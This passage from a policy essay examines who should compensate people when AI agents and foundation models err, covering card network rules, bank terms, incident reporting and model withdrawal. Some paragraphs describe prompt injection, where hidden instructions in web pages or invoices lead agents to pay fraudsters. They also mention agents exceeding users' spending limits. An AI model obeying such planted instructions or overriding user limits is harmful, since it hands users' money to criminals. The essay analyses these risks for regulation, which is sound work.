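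In a third version, criminals hide instructions in web pages, and AI agents that read them send money to the criminals. If 5,000 people lose €400 each, the total is €2 million. An immediate refund works best here because bank records show every loss. Blocking the agent from making payments also helps, because the theft would otherwise continue. But if the criminals copied private documents instead of taking money, there would be no recorded sum to refund. Presumed fault would then be more useful, because the provider holds the security logs.

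### When an AI agent makes the wrong payment

Payments by AI agents come closer to meeting the five conditions than any other use of a foundation model. Banks record the amount, card networks already have common rules, and the large banks that issue cards can fund refunds. In April, Fortune (2026) described adoption as fairly limited. By July, according to TinyFish, Visa was reporting agent purchases at European merchants, involving more than 30 card issuers.

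A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out. Card networks are trying to fix this by having the agent send a signed record of the customer's instructions with the payment.

American Express relies on such records for a refund promise called Agent Purchase Protection, which it announced in April 2026. An executive told This Week in Fintech that the promise applies only if the agent is registered with the company and shares what the customer asked for. The executive gave the example of a customer who wants a flight once the price falls below a set amount. If the limit was $300 and the agent paid $450, American Express could see the mistake in its own records.

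Visa's rules of October 2026, by contrast, make the cardholder responsible for whatever the registered provider of an AI agent does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The provider must check the customer's identity and consent, buy only within the limits the customer set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight disputed payments, describes the rules in detail.

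The rules contain no special procedure for a customer whose agent ignored those limits, so the dispute follows the ordinary process. If the customer accepts that the agent placed the order but complains about the item or price, the merchant pays unless it can show that the order matched the customer's instructions and the product listing.

American Express could act alone because it runs a closed network, whereas Visa and Mastercard would need thousands of banks to agree. Mastercard's public rules do not mention AI agents, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. On its website, Mastercard asks whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the customer should pay for an agent's mistake, and says it is working on standards with partners, including AI companies.

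| How the agent pays | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
| --- | --- |
| American Express card, with a registered agent and shared instructions | American Express protects eligible cardholders, but has not said how it treats merchants |
| Visa card, with a registered agent | The cardholder under Visa's rule, though an ordinary dispute may shift the loss to the merchant |
| Mastercard | No public rule for agents, so ordinary dispute rules apply |
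| Wells Fargo account, with an outside agent | The customer, under the bank's terms |
| UK bank transfer after a fraudster tricks the agent | Unclear |
| Stablecoin, a digital token tied to a currency | Usually the customer, because there is no standard right to reverse the payment |

Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November 2026, make customers responsible for their AI agents' mistakes, and that several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that major banks are making customers fully liable for transfers that an assistant gets wrong.

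American law doesn't let a bank's terms take away a consumer's rights over unauthorised electronic transfers, but those rights may not cover a customer whose AI agent buys the wrong thing. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that is supposed to buy a replacement filter and buys the wrong one at double the price. Because the customer gave the agent access, the payment may count as authorised.

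British law has the same gap for fraud. RUSI imagines a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them. The bank can argue that the refund rule for unauthorised payments doesn't apply, because the owner agreed in advance to let the agent pay. The scam refund rule may not apply either, since it covers fraudsters who deceive a person. The owner could get no refund under either rule, although each would have covered a similar loss if no agent had been involved.

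Customers should arguably bear the losses from some mistakes, because they decide how much freedom to give the agent. TinyFish contrasts an order to buy a particular item from a particular seller for under $200 by Friday with a request to "find me something good". A customer who gives the vague instruction and dislikes the result should probably not get a refund. But if a customer sets a $200 limit and the agent spends $400, it is hard to see why the customer should pay, since they have done what a careful customer can do.

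### Sending the bill to the agent's provider

The company that runs the agent is usually best placed to prevent such mistakes, but Chargeflow found no card rule that makes that company pay for them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for a limited group of American subscribers, who approve each purchase with a check such as a face scan. Under its terms, OpenAI does not decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it to. The approval step should prevent many errors, but it removes much of the convenience of having an agent.

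Ordinary dispute rules could penalise merchants for a systemic failure they didn't cause. In the US, the EU and some other regions, Visa's monitoring programme applies to merchants whose fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 a month and reach 1.5% of their online Visa sales. Suppose a shop makes 100,000 such sales a month, and a faulty agent update leads to 2,000 disputed orders. The shop's ratio would be at least 2%, so it could face penalties as well as losing the sales.

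The card networks' rules for stolen card data offer a better model. A network can identify payments from each registered agent, so it could likewise estimate how many extra disputes a faulty agent caused and bill the agent's provider. If an agent normally causes 200 disputes a day and a bad update raises that to 5,200 for four days, the update has caused 20,000 extra disputes. At $80 per dispute, the network would charge the provider $1.6 million.

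This would avoid much of the difficulty of tracing individual wrong answers to a fault. The provider owes for the increase in disputes and the cardholders get their money either way, so nobody has to know which of the 20,800 disputes the update caused. The estimate of the increase would still need adjusting for busy shopping days, and for customers who hear about the fault and dispute purchases they had been happy with.

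Regulators have mostly asked questions so far. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in March 2026 that it would consider whether agent payments need new or changed rules (Payment Expert, 2026). The same month, Britain's competition authority confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. But the law firm Pinsent Masons points out that a person who gives an agent £100 a month to spend has not approved any particular payment, so it is unclear which payments would count as unauthorised.

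In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked in August 2025 who should count as a consumer's representative when software requests financial data. FBT Gibbons notes that answering that question would not determine who pays for an agent's error.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would help with evidence by having consumers who set up an agent choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet set limits, or none. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The proposal does not say how to divide losses between customers, merchants and AI companies, a question the payment processor Worldpay considers largely unresolved except in cases of straightforward fraud. The European Parliament and member states have yet to agree on the proposal.

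### Incident reports as a trigger

Outside the payments industry, no network counts disputes, so a tariff or pool would need someone to declare that a failure had happened. An official incident report could serve as that declaration. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, similar to American rules on cyberattacks against listed companies. They also recommend a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation safety. Anonymous reports can help engineers learn from mistakes, but they could not trigger compensation because nobody would know whose users to pay.

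The disclosure rule for listed companies has a different weakness. It applies when a cyberattack is material, which roughly means it would matter to a reasonable investor. An €18 million loss that falls on other people might not matter much to investors in a company worth hundreds of billions.

The reporting thresholds in existing AI laws are also too high to cover the tax error. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrong tax allowance would probably not qualify. California's reporting duty covers even more extreme events, and the state exempts the reports from its public records law, so victims could not easily use one to support a claim.

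A broader duty would give providers a reason to hide their errors, as DigiNotar hid its break-in. Suppose that reporting the tax error would cost the provider €18 million, and that there is a 30% chance of someone else discovering it. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of only €5.4 million. For reporting to be cheaper, the penalty for hiding the error would have to exceed €42 million. With a penalty of exactly €42 million, a provider that was found out would pay €60 million in total, and 30% of that is €18 million, the same as the cost of reporting.

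Letting a regulator open the scheme would be safer than relying on the provider alone. The regulator could do so after its own investigation, or when a set number of deployers reported the same fault within a day and supplied their logs. Deployers would have a reason to report because their customers would be waiting for compensation. Some might report normal mistakes as a fault, so the regulator would need to repeat a sample of the questions on the model version in use at the time. Providers would therefore have to keep old versions available for testing for a while after replacing them.

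### Who could impose a rulebook

Browser makers can impose rules on certificate authorities because a website certificate is of little use if the main browsers reject it. Nobody has as much power over AI providers, because they can sell directly to the public, but several groups control part of their business.

Visa has something close to a browser maker's power over agent payments. Visa says its main rulebook governs the participation of its financial institution clients, but its October rules also set duties for agent providers and let Visa disqualify them. Visa could make compensation a condition of staying in the programme. However, its power covers only card payments, and a provider that found the terms too costly might move to stablecoins, which would leave customers with less protection than before.

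Banks can also block AI agents from customers' accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes banks detecting customers' personal agents there. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that major banks are restricting these agents for security reasons. Like browsers, banks can act quickly and without proving a loss. But a bank that sells its own assistant has a commercial reason to block a rival's. Google is in a similar position when it judges certificate authorities that compete with its own.

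Cloud platforms could require the providers whose models they sell to join a compensation scheme. But a provider that refused could still sell directly, which weakens the platforms' leverage. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so these platforms may not be eager to impose costs on those providers.

Governments are the remaining option. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model across every sales channel in the EU. The provider can challenge that decision in court, whereas a certificate authority generally can't when a browser maker removes it. But the Act does not let the Commission order compensation. A rulebook that made providers pay for more than mistaken purchases would almost certainly need new legislation.

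### What withdrawing a model would cost

The disruption caused by a withdrawal depends on how much is withdrawn. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one in about a day, and users didn't have to do anything. Banning a provider would be much more disruptive. If 10,000 firms each had to spend €5,000 testing a replacement, the total cost would be €50 million, nearly three times the losses in the tax case. The replacement might also make some of the same mistakes.

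Google's lenient treatment of Entrust's existing customers would not work well for a faulty foundation model. Chrome could keep accepting Entrust's older certificates because they did not change. A model produces new answers every day, so letting existing customers keep a faulty version would mean more wrong answers. A gradual ban might suit a provider that has been careless but has no known fault in its current model. Existing customers could stay for a year while the provider took on no new ones.

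A less disruptive option is to block the model from one use. When Visa disqualifies an agent provider, the provider loses access to Visa's programme, but its customers can still use the model for other tasks, such as writing letters. A tax authority could stop accepting returns from apps that use a faulty version until the provider corrects it. This works only where a gatekeeper controls the use, as a tax authority does with electronic returns, so it could not stop people from asking a general chatbot about their taxes.

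### The case against borrowing these designs

Perhaps the most serious objection is that foundation models have too many uses for one scheme to suit them all. Users with little at stake would also subsidise those with more. If a model had 50 million users, splitting the €18 million equally would mean each paid 36 cents, and most of the money would come from people who never asked about tax. If only the two million who did ask were charged, each would pay €9.

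This is a strong argument against one scheme for all harm from AI, but a much weaker one against a scheme for a single use with clear records. Purchases made by AI agents are one such use, and American Express already offers a scheme for them. Tax penalties might be another such use. But narrow schemes leave out many serious losses, including those of people who quit a job or made a bad investment on a model's advice.

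Another objection is that deployers can often prevent harm more easily. In the tax case, the app firm could have looked up the allowance in an official table in a few minutes, whereas the provider would have to test its model on every country's tax rules. Deployers also change the models they use. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a model's original developer is unlikely to foresee every risk that others create by modifying it.

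But the firms that modify models can also miss risks. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which further training on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's safety features. There are also many of these firms. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows such modifications, rose from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues expect rules for the original developers to be necessary, although they are writing about dangers such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism rather than compensation.

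The tax case suggests a way to divide the cost. The provider should pay if it changed the model without notice, since the app firm had no particular reason to repeat its checks. If the firm ignored an announced change, it should pay instead. Singapore's framework for phishing losses assigns blame similarly, using a written list of duties. In either case, customers should get their money first, since they can't know which company broke its duty.

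A different objection is that open-weight models may have no operator to charge. Making the developer pay for every later use, as the Future of Life Institute's bill might, could discourage it from publishing weights. If these models were entirely exempt, firms could easily avoid the scheme by switching to one, which would leave their customers without cover.

The objection is strongest for someone who downloads a model and runs it at home, because that person has no provider to claim from and would have to bear the loss. But most people who depend on an open model use it through a company that runs it for them, as AWS does with Qwen. That company can keep logs, restore an older version and pay refunds. Williams and colleagues add that a firm with access to the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one that modifies a closed model through the provider's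 servers. A scheme could therefore charge whoever offers the model as a service. Many of these companies are small, so the scheme would also have to require them to carry insurance, but insurers currently exclude some of the losses that the policies would need to cover.
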